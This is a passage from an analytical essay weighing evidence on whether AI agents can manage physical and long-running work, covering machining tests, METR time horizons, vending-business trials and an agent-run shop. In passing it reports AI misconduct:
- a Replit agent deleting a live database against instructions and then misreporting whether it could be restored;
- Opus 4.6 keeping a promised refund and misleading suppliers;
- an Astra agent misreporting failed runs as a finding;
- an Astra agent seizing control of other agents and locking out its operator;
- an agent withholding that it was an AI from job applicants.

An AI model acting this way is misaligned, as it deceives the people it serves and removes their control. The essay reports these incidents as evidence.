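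Starship seems to have grown slowly partly for commercial reasons, and better AI alone would not have raised the profit on a delivered lunch. If so, robots should spread faster where more money is at stake. The operator of a large data centre, for example, might accept robots that need frequent repairs, because an outage can cost far more than a late lunch.

Scaling up would take time even with a good robot. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* criticises the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner for imagining robot factories that copy themselves across the Nevada desert. A factory needs mined materials and components, so producing many more robots means expanding those supplies too. Every step that needs people or official approval is slow.

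Testing is another possible source of delay. In the comments on Understanding AI, Lee argues that a million AI systems could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Like Reed, he distrusts simulation without such checks, and he adds that a supplier may have given the wrong specifications for a part. A reader replied that engineers build skyscrapers without going through a series of prototypes that collapse. The skyscraper is the better comparison for data centres, since their builders can largely rely on proven equipment and known designs. But Lee's point about wrong specifications applies to any building, and it is one reason to test the power and cooling before installing the computers.

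Lee's two robot examples concern machines that replace workers, so they are weak evidence about an AI that directs workers. He conceded to Asterisk that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as it told them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He disagrees most sharply with Cotra about when AI could manage without people. He thinks that is decades away, while she thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years.

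### Questions that evidence could answer

The disagreement comes down to six questions.

1. Does a model know enough to direct physical work? Researchers could give novices the same unfamiliar repair, with a model advising some of them and an experienced tradesperson advising others by phone. Lee thinks that much know-how is unwritten and scattered among workers, so that restarting the world's chip factories from textbooks alone might take decades. If he is right, the novices with a model should do clearly worse, especially on jobs that manuals cover badly.

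2. How often does an agent make a costly mistake that it fails to notice over weeks of untidy work? The relevant comparison is a competent human manager with the same budget and the same contractors. Waymo's history suggests measuring the rare failures separately, because an average score can look excellent long before a system is safe to leave alone.

3. Will skilled people do long physical jobs for an AI at normal rates when they know who is giving the instructions? Trials could record how many refuse, how many stop halfway and how many report a request that looks suspicious. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to be easy to find enough willing people, while Lee would expect secret or alarming projects to attract attention quickly.

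4. How much of the equipment in a working building or plant can somebody operate through software, with nobody on site? An engineer could count the valves, pumps and switches that accept remote commands, then list the faults that still require a visit. If the list is short, an AI with access could do much of the daily work, and keeping it out of the controls would be a valuable safeguard.

5. What happens when an existing robot gets a better controller and no new hardware? A large improvement on real repair work would support Cotra's view that control is the main limit. If the robot still drops small parts or wears out its joints within a week, Lee's concern about hands and repair costs is the more important one.

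6. How many people does it take to keep today's AI systems running, and is that number falling? Cotra wants somebody to map the whole chain of production and track the figure over time. A steep fall would count against Lee, unless it levelled off while scattered jobs at mines, power lines and cable routes still needed people.

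## What tests show about models' knowledge of physical work

A model that directs physical work needs some of the tacit knowledge that skilled workers have. In a thought experiment in Asterisk, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and only the machines and textbooks remain. Lee claims that restarting the world's chip factories might then take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. The people who remain still have hands, so they would struggle because they lack this know-how.

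Cotra replies that developers will already have trained AI systems on this work by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), because automating it is profitable. She adds that future systems may learn quickly enough to manage without such training. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that chip makers would gain much from automation. He suspects they have already automated most routine tasks, and that the remaining work is mostly repairs that need specialised knowledge. Cotra answers that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes their chips, so there will be strong pressure to expand production.

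Employers in ordinary metalworking also have a reason to record what machinists know before they retire. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly 70% of American machinists are over 45, and cited an estimate that skills shortages could leave 1.9 million manufacturing jobs unfilled by 2033.

### Planning how to machine a part

Machinists make parts by cutting metal away from a solid piece. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype rocket engine parts, has tested models on this work since GPT-4 came out. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025) describes the results. Karvonen gives a model a picture of a small brass part with its dimensions and asks for a detailed plan to make it on two computer-controlled machines: a lathe, which spins the part against a cutting tool, and a mill, which cuts a clamped part with a spinning tool.

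The part is a rod 3/16 of an inch across and more than ten times as long. It has fine threads, two flat faces on opposite sides near one end, and a small hole through the side near the other. Karvonen says most machinists would consider the part routine.

A valid plan has to stop the rod from bending or vibrating when the tool presses on it. Karvonen might start with a 3/4-inch diameter bar and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, so that the uncut metal supports the part as the tool moves along. Mentors commonly teach this, but it contradicts the usual textbook advice to take several light passes. The plan also has to clamp the part where the next feature is still within reach, and use a drill that will not hit the wider section beside the hole.

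Most of the models failed before they got to any of this, because they could not see the part properly. Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5 and o1-pro missed the flat faces or the holes, and some models invented holes running along the rod. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, identifying most of the main features in about one attempt in four, but it always missed the rounded corners of the flat faces, which a machinist needs to know about when choosing a cutter.

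Even when Gemini interpreted the part more or less correctly, its plans were unusable. They typically called for clamping one end of the rod in a block, cutting the features at the other end, and then turning the block 90 degrees to drill the remaining hole. But that hole belongs in the end the block is gripping, so the drill cannot reach it. When Karvonen asked about vibration, Gemini suggested pressing a support against the free end, a standard remedy for long parts, but the pressure would probably bend a soft brass rod this thin.

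Karvonen has kept running the test on newer models. In 2026 he reported some progress in vision, although no model could identify every feature consistently. He found little or no progress in spatial or mechanical reasoning. Claude Fable 5 did no better than earlier models. A preview version of DeepSeek V4 identified the part's features better than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but then proposed standing the rod upright and drilling into its end, when the hole should go through its side.

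This test covers one part, and one person judges the answers. Another test gives a somewhat better picture of the models. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer, gave models, including Claude Opus 4.6, engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe. He wrote 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks for each part, covering things like the choice of tool and the order of the cuts. Models sometimes produced a workable plan for the simpler part, but never for the harder one.

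The models were good at several things that a beginner might get wrong. They usually put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of the permitted range of sizes. When Andy offered them a bar long enough for the part but with too little extra metal to hold it by, every model noticed the problem. However, they sometimes confused two diameters or forgot a step they had got right elsewhere. Asking them to review their own plans did not improve the scores, even when Andy added 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

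Andy found that even plans scoring above 95% on these checks usually contained at least one mistake that would ruin the part. One such mistake was leaving out the support at the free end of the bar. Karvonen thinks the same kind of support would bend his brass rod, so a machinist has to know when the textbook remedy applies.

### Learning by trial and error

Cotra's second reply depends on AI systems being able to work things out by trial and error. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025), designed at Princeton, tests this by having an agent build structures out of cubes with a simulated robot arm. The agent receives the position of every cube as text. It can give commands such as "pick up cube 1 and put it here", which ordinary software turns into arm movements.

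The researchers tested agents on 50 of the 51 tasks, 23 easy and 27 hard. The easy tasks mostly involve picking up cubes and putting them down in a sensible order. The hard ones require the agent to discover how to make the structure stand, for example by using a spare cube as temporary scaffolding or a counterweight.

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were among the strongest available in March 2026. In one version of the test, agents had three attempts at each task and wrote themselves notes about what had gone wrong. They succeeded on over 90% of the easy tasks on average, but the best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, solved only two of the 27 hard tasks.

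One of the hard tasks is to build a T from three cubes, with one at the bottom and two side by side on top. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube is 2 cm from the middle, exactly above the edge of the bottom cube, and the upper cubes fall off. Turning the bottom cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach about 2.8 cm from the middle, far enough to support both cubes.

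The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 never found this solution. It kept placing an upper cube in the same way and watching it fall. In its notes, it correctly identified the problem as instability, but suggested that the two upper cubes would hold each other up if it could place both. By the end it had concluded that placing two of the three cubes was the best possible result. It had listed "angling" a cube as a possible solution, but thought this was unlikely to work and didn't try it.

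In another task, the agent had to get two cubes to stay in mid-air, one above the other. It guessed that an invisible support lay underneath, although its first attempt had already shown that cubes placed there ended up on the ground. The arm could have picked up both cubes together and held them.

In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach (2026) argue that poor exploration is the main bottleneck. The agents nearly always chose actions meant to solve the task immediately, and rarely tried something just to see what would happen. They also made planning errors, such as trying to put a cube where there already was one, and had trouble with fine control. For example, they rarely nudged a cube into place.

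Some of the difficulty may come from working with coordinates instead of images. Ghugare and colleagues partly accept this criticism, but they point out that the same agents solved easy tasks with up to nine cubes. The agents also had only three attempts, and a person building a T by typing coordinates might need more than that too. The researchers ran each test only once because of the cost.

Ghugare and colleagues also tested seven reinforcement learning algorithms that started with no knowledge and learned only by practicing with a simulated arm. None succeeded on the more complicated structures, even those with four cubes or fewer.

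Models make similar mistakes in tests with nothing physical in them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how the two models played simple computer games whose rules they had to discover. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but often failed to turn it into a plan. Newer models are much better at these games. The best score was 0.5% in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The March results on building with cubes may therefore be out of date too.

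### Reading drawings and doing engineering work

An agent running a building project would need to read engineering drawings much more often than plan how to cut a brass rod. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 large drawings of machines, buildings and transport projects. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged about 53%, with 59% on mechanical drawings and 49% on architectural ones. An answer counted as correct only if every essential detail was right.

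In a sample of wrong answers, only 12% of the errors came from misreading a detail, while 17% came from connecting a detail to the wrong object and 47% from misunderstanding how the objects were related, for example across two views of the same thing. The remaining 23% were mistakes in the final reasoning.

When Li and colleagues gave four models enlarged sections of each drawing as well as the whole, the average score rose from 36% to 49%. It rose about as much when the models could search for several relevant areas and look at them again. But when the models had to pick out the likely target areas first and then reread those, their average on mechanical drawings fell from 44% to 36%.

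*Enginuity* (2026) found a similar pattern in diagrams from American military service manuals. Models found between 61% and 87% of the components, but scored only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 on questions that required reasoning about the diagram. Construction work also requires keeping many documents consistent with each other. *AEC-Bench* (2026) has 196 tasks of this kind. Agents designed for programming could do some of them, but had trouble linking information to the right place in a drawing, checking every page and coordinating several documents.

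Agents do much better on engineering work that consists mainly of data and software. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight projects that engineers had already completed, such as forecasting energy use and scheduling a building's equipment. Agents averaged 78 out of 100, compared with 84 for the engineers. Each attempt took an agent about nine minutes and cost 58 cents, while the engineers reported spending between 8 and 160 hours. The comparison is fair because a person could also do all of this work remotely, but eight projects is a small sample.

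The agents' results depended heavily on how clear the request was. The engineers first wrote requests as if giving the work to a colleague, and agents working from these averaged 27. The researchers then used a language model to question the engineers about anything vague or missing and write a fuller version. With this version, the average rose to 75 and the share of successful attempts from 5% to 76%.

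The fuller version also specified which files to hand in and how the researchers would score them, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what the markers wanted. A manager on a building site rarely receives such complete instructions, and a good one knows which questions to ask, but in this test someone else had already asked them.

Jiang and colleagues also gave agents the engineers' advice, including useful procedures and common mistakes. The advice did not reliably improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The models may already have known most of what the engineers could put into words, or the engineers may have left out what mattered most. Either way, asking experts to write down what they know may not be enough to pass on their tacit knowledge.

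### What a body would fix

General-purpose models read mechanical drawings unreliably. *MechVQA* (2026), which contains 21,000 questions about 3,300 such drawings, offers a specially trained model as an alternative. Enlarging the images helps, and more training on drawings might too. A body would not help a model that misreads a drawing, because the model already has the drawing in front of it.

Missing data is a harder problem. Like Reed, Karvonen contrasts physical work with programming, which leaves a detailed written record. In a machinist's work, most of the equivalent detail is in how the tools, metal and forces interact, and nobody has a convenient way to record it. However, Andy suspects that machine shops have hard drives full of drawings alongside the instructions their machines followed to make the parts. A developer could train a model on these without giving it a body.

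Other information comes through touch. A finger can feel a thousandth-of-an-inch step that would not show up on video, and machinists use such details to work out what has gone wrong. Something physical has to collect this information, but it could be a sensor on a machine or on a worker's glove. A robot could collect it too, but it would make expensive mistakes while learning, as Karvonen did when he caused thousands of dollars of damage in his early years as a machinist. A body also would not speed up late feedback, such as rot that appears years after somebody applied waterproofing badly.

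Placing the block over the point to be drilled is a reasoning error. A machinist could spot it by reading the plan, so it doesn't come from the model's current lack of hands. If a robot followed the plan, the mistake would show up when the drill hit the block, but a simulation could reveal it more cheaply. Karvonen says that existing software accurately simulates most operations on these machines, although many other manufacturing processes have no good simulation. Either kind of feedback helps only if the model then changes its plan, which the agents building the T failed to do.

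Models may have failed to improve on the brass rod because they lack practice or because they lack something only a body can provide. Karvonen suggests that developers may not have put much effort into this kind of work, and he is unsure how hard it would be to improve. A better test would be to train a model on many machining records and simulated cuts, then give it parts it had never seen. If it still clamped them over their own holes, the case that models need a body would be much stronger.

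An agent running a building project could avoid much of this problem by sending the drawing to a machine shop and letting the machinist plan the cuts. It would still have to read the drawing well enough to notice if the wrong part came back.

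## How agents fare on long tasks in untidy settings

Besides catching wrong parts, an agent running a months-long project has to remember what it ordered, change the schedule when a delivery is late, and work out which of two contradictory emails is right. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities in computer work, such as writing software, running a small business or looking after servers. A person could do nearly all of this work remotely, so lacking a body doesn't explain an agent's failures at it.

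### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit research group, produces the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can manage. It has more than a hundred tasks and pays experienced programmers and security specialists to do most of them. For each of these tasks, it averages the times of the people who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the chance is 80%.

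A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the job, such as a freelancer who has never seen the code before.

Tasks at a model's 50% horizon can vary widely in how reliably the model completes them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely hand over the tasks that GPT-5 always completes, but would first have to identify them.

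The 50% horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours (*Misplaced panic over AI progress*), and the technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at four hours (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true 50% figure for Mythos Preview could be much higher.

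### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent completes and some that it fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of METR's hardest tasks, and Lee points out that the confidence interval around its estimated 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and that much longer ones are now needed.

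Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. To time people on a week-long task, METR has to pay several experts for a week each, including any who fail. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. The statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

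The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the figure for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

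METR published a major update in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes METR's new tests, which include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of the latter, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on some other abilities was still exponential.

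### What makes real work messier

METR uses "messiness" for the features that make real tasks harder than test tasks of the same length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers rated their longer tasks on 16 such features, including whether the surroundings change while the agent works and whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake. The average task had about three of these features, and none had more than eight. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

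Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but they had improved at about the same rate on both, so the results are not evidence that progress stops when tasks get messy.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measure means little, quoting the researchers' own list of differences between their tasks and real ones. A program scores every answer, which rules out very open-ended tasks. No task involves other agents, few involve a tight budget, and few penalize a single mistake. A construction manager faces all of these difficulties at once. Contractors have their own interests, the crane is hired by the day, and a trench dug in the wrong place may cut through a cable.

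Automatic scoring makes agents look better than they are, even at programming. In a 2025 follow-up study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR's staff reviewed was good enough to use without further work. Typical problems were missing documentation and poor test coverage, which maintainers care about but the automatic tests did not check.

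AI companies have begun to publish data on how agents do on their own staff's work. Naam calculates from this data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts who know the work well about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He mentions an estimate that such experts may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. At ten times, OpenAI's 16 minutes would be 2 hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale, which is still less than the four hours for Mythos Preview. The OpenAI data run to October 2026, months after Mythos Preview appeared, so a lack of newer models does not explain the gap.

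### Chained steps and mistakes that cannot be undone

In the earlier calculation, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and corrects nothing has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. Suppose instead that it notices 90% of its errors and retries each of those steps once, with the same 99% chance of success. The probability that a given step ends well is then

0.99 + (0.01 × 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.99891

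and the probability that all 100 do is 0.99891 to the power of 100, or about 90%.

This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that misunderstands the problem may repeat its mistake, as the agent trying to build a T from cubes did. If only half of the retries succeed, the figure for 100 steps falls from 90% to about 58%.

It also assumes that the agent can go back and fix its errors. Retrying doesn't help once the concrete has set around a misplaced pipe or a factory has built a transformer for the wrong voltage. If 10 of the 100 steps are irreversible, so that any error in them ruins the job, the chance of finishing falls from 90% to 82%. If 50 are irreversible, it falls to 57%.

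For irreversible steps, the agent has to catch errors before it acts. A colleague who checks each order against the drawings and stops nine out of ten wrong orders would restore the original 90%, provided the agent can then correct them. An agent directing a project could use its most careful checks, or ask for a person's approval, only at these steps, but it would first have to recognise them.

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could greatly change the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to rise at a similar rate to the others.

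The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents behave much as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. On that model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, close to the 4 hours that Naam gives for Mythos Preview. Its 99% horizon would be only about 14 minutes. Extending the type of curve METR uses through the 16-hour and 4-hour points gives about 10 minutes. Both 99% estimates go well beyond the data, but an agent that can often do two days' work may still be unsafe to leave alone for an hour when mistakes are serious.

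### Office and freelance work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

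One of Astra's mistakes shows why a manager could not simply accept the 65%. Astra was running a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Anyone who read only the report would have been misled, and would have had to check the experiment's set-up to find the error.

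In the same study, Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with those two models and four others, none of which met the standard for employees.

Agents scored much lower on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Almost 46% of the failures involved work below professional standard, and nearly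 36% involved incomplete or malformed files. These agents are about a year older than Fable 5.1, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. They do show that an agent can do well on academic tests and still fail most paid projects.

Agents also seem to gain less than people do from a larger budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2, and METR estimated that human experts spent about $2,500 on each further 1% improvement. Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up under checking. METR estimated that hiring people became the better use of the money after at most $3,300 of spending on a model,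 and after much less for most of the models.

Some much longer jobs have gone well. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This is a company's account of its own product, and one success does not show how many attempts failed, but it is still strong evidence that agents don't necessarily fail after a few hours. Software suits agents unusually well because they can run the code, see at once whether it works, and return to an earlier version if it doesn't. The same model scored 51% on AutomationBench, a test of ordinary business procedures.

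Clear goals help too. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. His review is based on his and other users' impressions, but it fits the results from METR and Epoch.

Starting a business is a less tidy goal. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It wrote the first issues using public agendas from 201 local governments, set prices, and drafted a marketing plan. That is an impressive start, but it doesn't show whether anybody will pay for the newsletter.

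### Running a vending business

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, has studied how they run businesses over longer periods. In *Vending-Bench*, published in February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine. An agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run could last months of simulated time.

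Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing its five runs with an average of about $2,200 in money and stock. One person who tried the same task for five hours ended with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Agents forgot orders, or assumed goods had arrived as soon as the delivery date came, and then failed to recover. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report a financial crime to the FBI.

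The breakdowns seem to have started with one false belief, such as that a delivery had arrived, which the agent then relied on instead of checking. A lack of memory does not seem to explain them. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the breakdowns and the point at which this space filled up, and the agents also had tools for keeping notes.

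In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an agent in a real business, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves. The business's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

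Most of the losses came from bad decisions. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It bought tungsten cubes because an employee asked for one, then sold them at a loss. Employees also talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it said it would end the discounts, but it offered them again within days. It also once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

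A person running the shop from home would have had the same channels and the same helpers to fill the shelves. Even with little knowledge of vending, that person would probably have taken the $100 and remembered why the discounts had to stop. Having hands would not have prevented the poor judgement shown in the tungsten sales or the failure to learn shown in the return of the discounts.

The second phase supports this reading. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave the agent better tools for tracking customers and costs, and made it look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. The agent then rarely had a losing week, although it still had no body. Because Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Other weaknesses remained. The agent was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until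 somebody told it that American law has banned such deals since 1958. Andon Labs has since put an agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco.

Newer models also did better at running the simulated business. In a harder version from November 2025, which covers a full year and includes dishonest suppliers, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6, tested three months later, made about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and it misled suppliers about what their competitors charged. A real contractor who caught an agent doing this might well refuse to work for it again.

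### Agents on live computing systems

Looking after servers is the part of running a data centre that agents can already do without anybody touching the equipment. *ITBench*, which a team led by IBM researchers published in February 2025, tests agents on faults like those engineers face in cloud systems. An agent might learn that a website has slowed down, then have to find the cause in logs and measurements and fix it. The best agents resolved about 14% of these faults. Newer models are much better at programming, so current agents would probably do better. Human engineers also work on such faults through a screen and keyboard, often from home.

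A wrong command on a live system can do more damage than an unsolved fault. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

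The agent took an apparently irreversible step without permission, and was then wrong about whether anyone could reverse it. Better knowledge of databases might have prevented the second mistake but not the first, because Lemkin had already given the agent the only information it needed to avoid that one. Replit responded by separating agents' development databases from live ones, so that the same mistake would destroy only test data.

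Agents can also interfere with each other. In *AI #196*, Zvi quotes Sy Campos, whose start-up uses a group of agents for its internal work. According to Campos, the trouble began when his cofounder asked about an old security flaw and content filters stopped the lead agent from working. An agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the cofounder out of his main way of controlling it. This is a founder's account of one incident, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. But it shows a kind of failure that METR's original tasks could not reveal, since none of them involved other agents.

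Operators of computing systems can easily limit this damage. They can copy a database before each change, test a command on a spare server, and withdraw an agent's access within seconds. In the earlier arithmetic, these measures turn irreversible steps into ones the agent can retry. The same precautions would protect much less of a building project, because an operator can't restore a flooded switchroom from a backup.

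## Getting people to do the physical work

An agent could hire contractors for a building project much more easily if it had an owner. A company that openly puts an agent in charge can sign the contracts, employ the staff and pay for mistakes, while an agent without such backing has nobody to do this. Almost all the evidence so far comes from agents with owners.

### How an agent staffed a shop

The best-documented example is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop opened on 1 April 2026 by Andon Labs, the start-up behind Project Vend. Its manager, Luna, is an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. They told it to open a shop and make a profit.

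Luna could not stock shelves, so it advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It sometimes did not say it was an AI unless asked, on the grounds that saying so would confuse candidates and put good ones off. When one applicant pointed out that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Felix Johnson, one of the first two people it hired, had been wary because of AI scams, according to Moneywise.

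Luna also hired painters. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, it found them on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. On another occasion it picked a painter based in Afghanistan, apparently because a menu listed locations alphabetically.

An agent can therefore find strangers, tell them what to do and pay them, at least when the job is painting a wall. But Luna relied on Andon Labs, which signed the lease and obtained the permits. The company also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes its explanation that nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the wages.

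It is harder to tell how closely Andon Labs supervises the daily running of the shop. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name published 13 days after the opening, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing staff schedules, mostly without human input. It says it consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or it faces a strategic question. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. Both accounts could be true, since small orders may not need approval, but an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence.

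### Mistakes in managing people

The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend and changed the plan only after discussing it with the team. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor.

Mona, the agent that manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, made a mistake that better shows the role of physical knowledge. According to the company, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas had the kind of knowledge people gain by working in a kitchen, but it only helped after Mona had ordered the eggs.

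Luna's best-known decision was to recommend dismissing an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had given the employee only repeated warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal in August 2026, after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own policies and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Staff at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna judged that a person should tell the employee in a conversation.

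Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. He also thinks that agents often fail to act unless somebody prompts them, as The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports. A better model might do better, though Luna's was not especially old. In an announcement included in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, Andon Labs said that Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and that most models would have made the same decision. The Next Web reports that Luna ran on Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model.

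Having hands would not have helped here, just as it would not have helped with the discounts in Project Vend. The lapse cost a small shop very little, but on a building site, a subcontractor who is late 17 times may delay every trade that follows.

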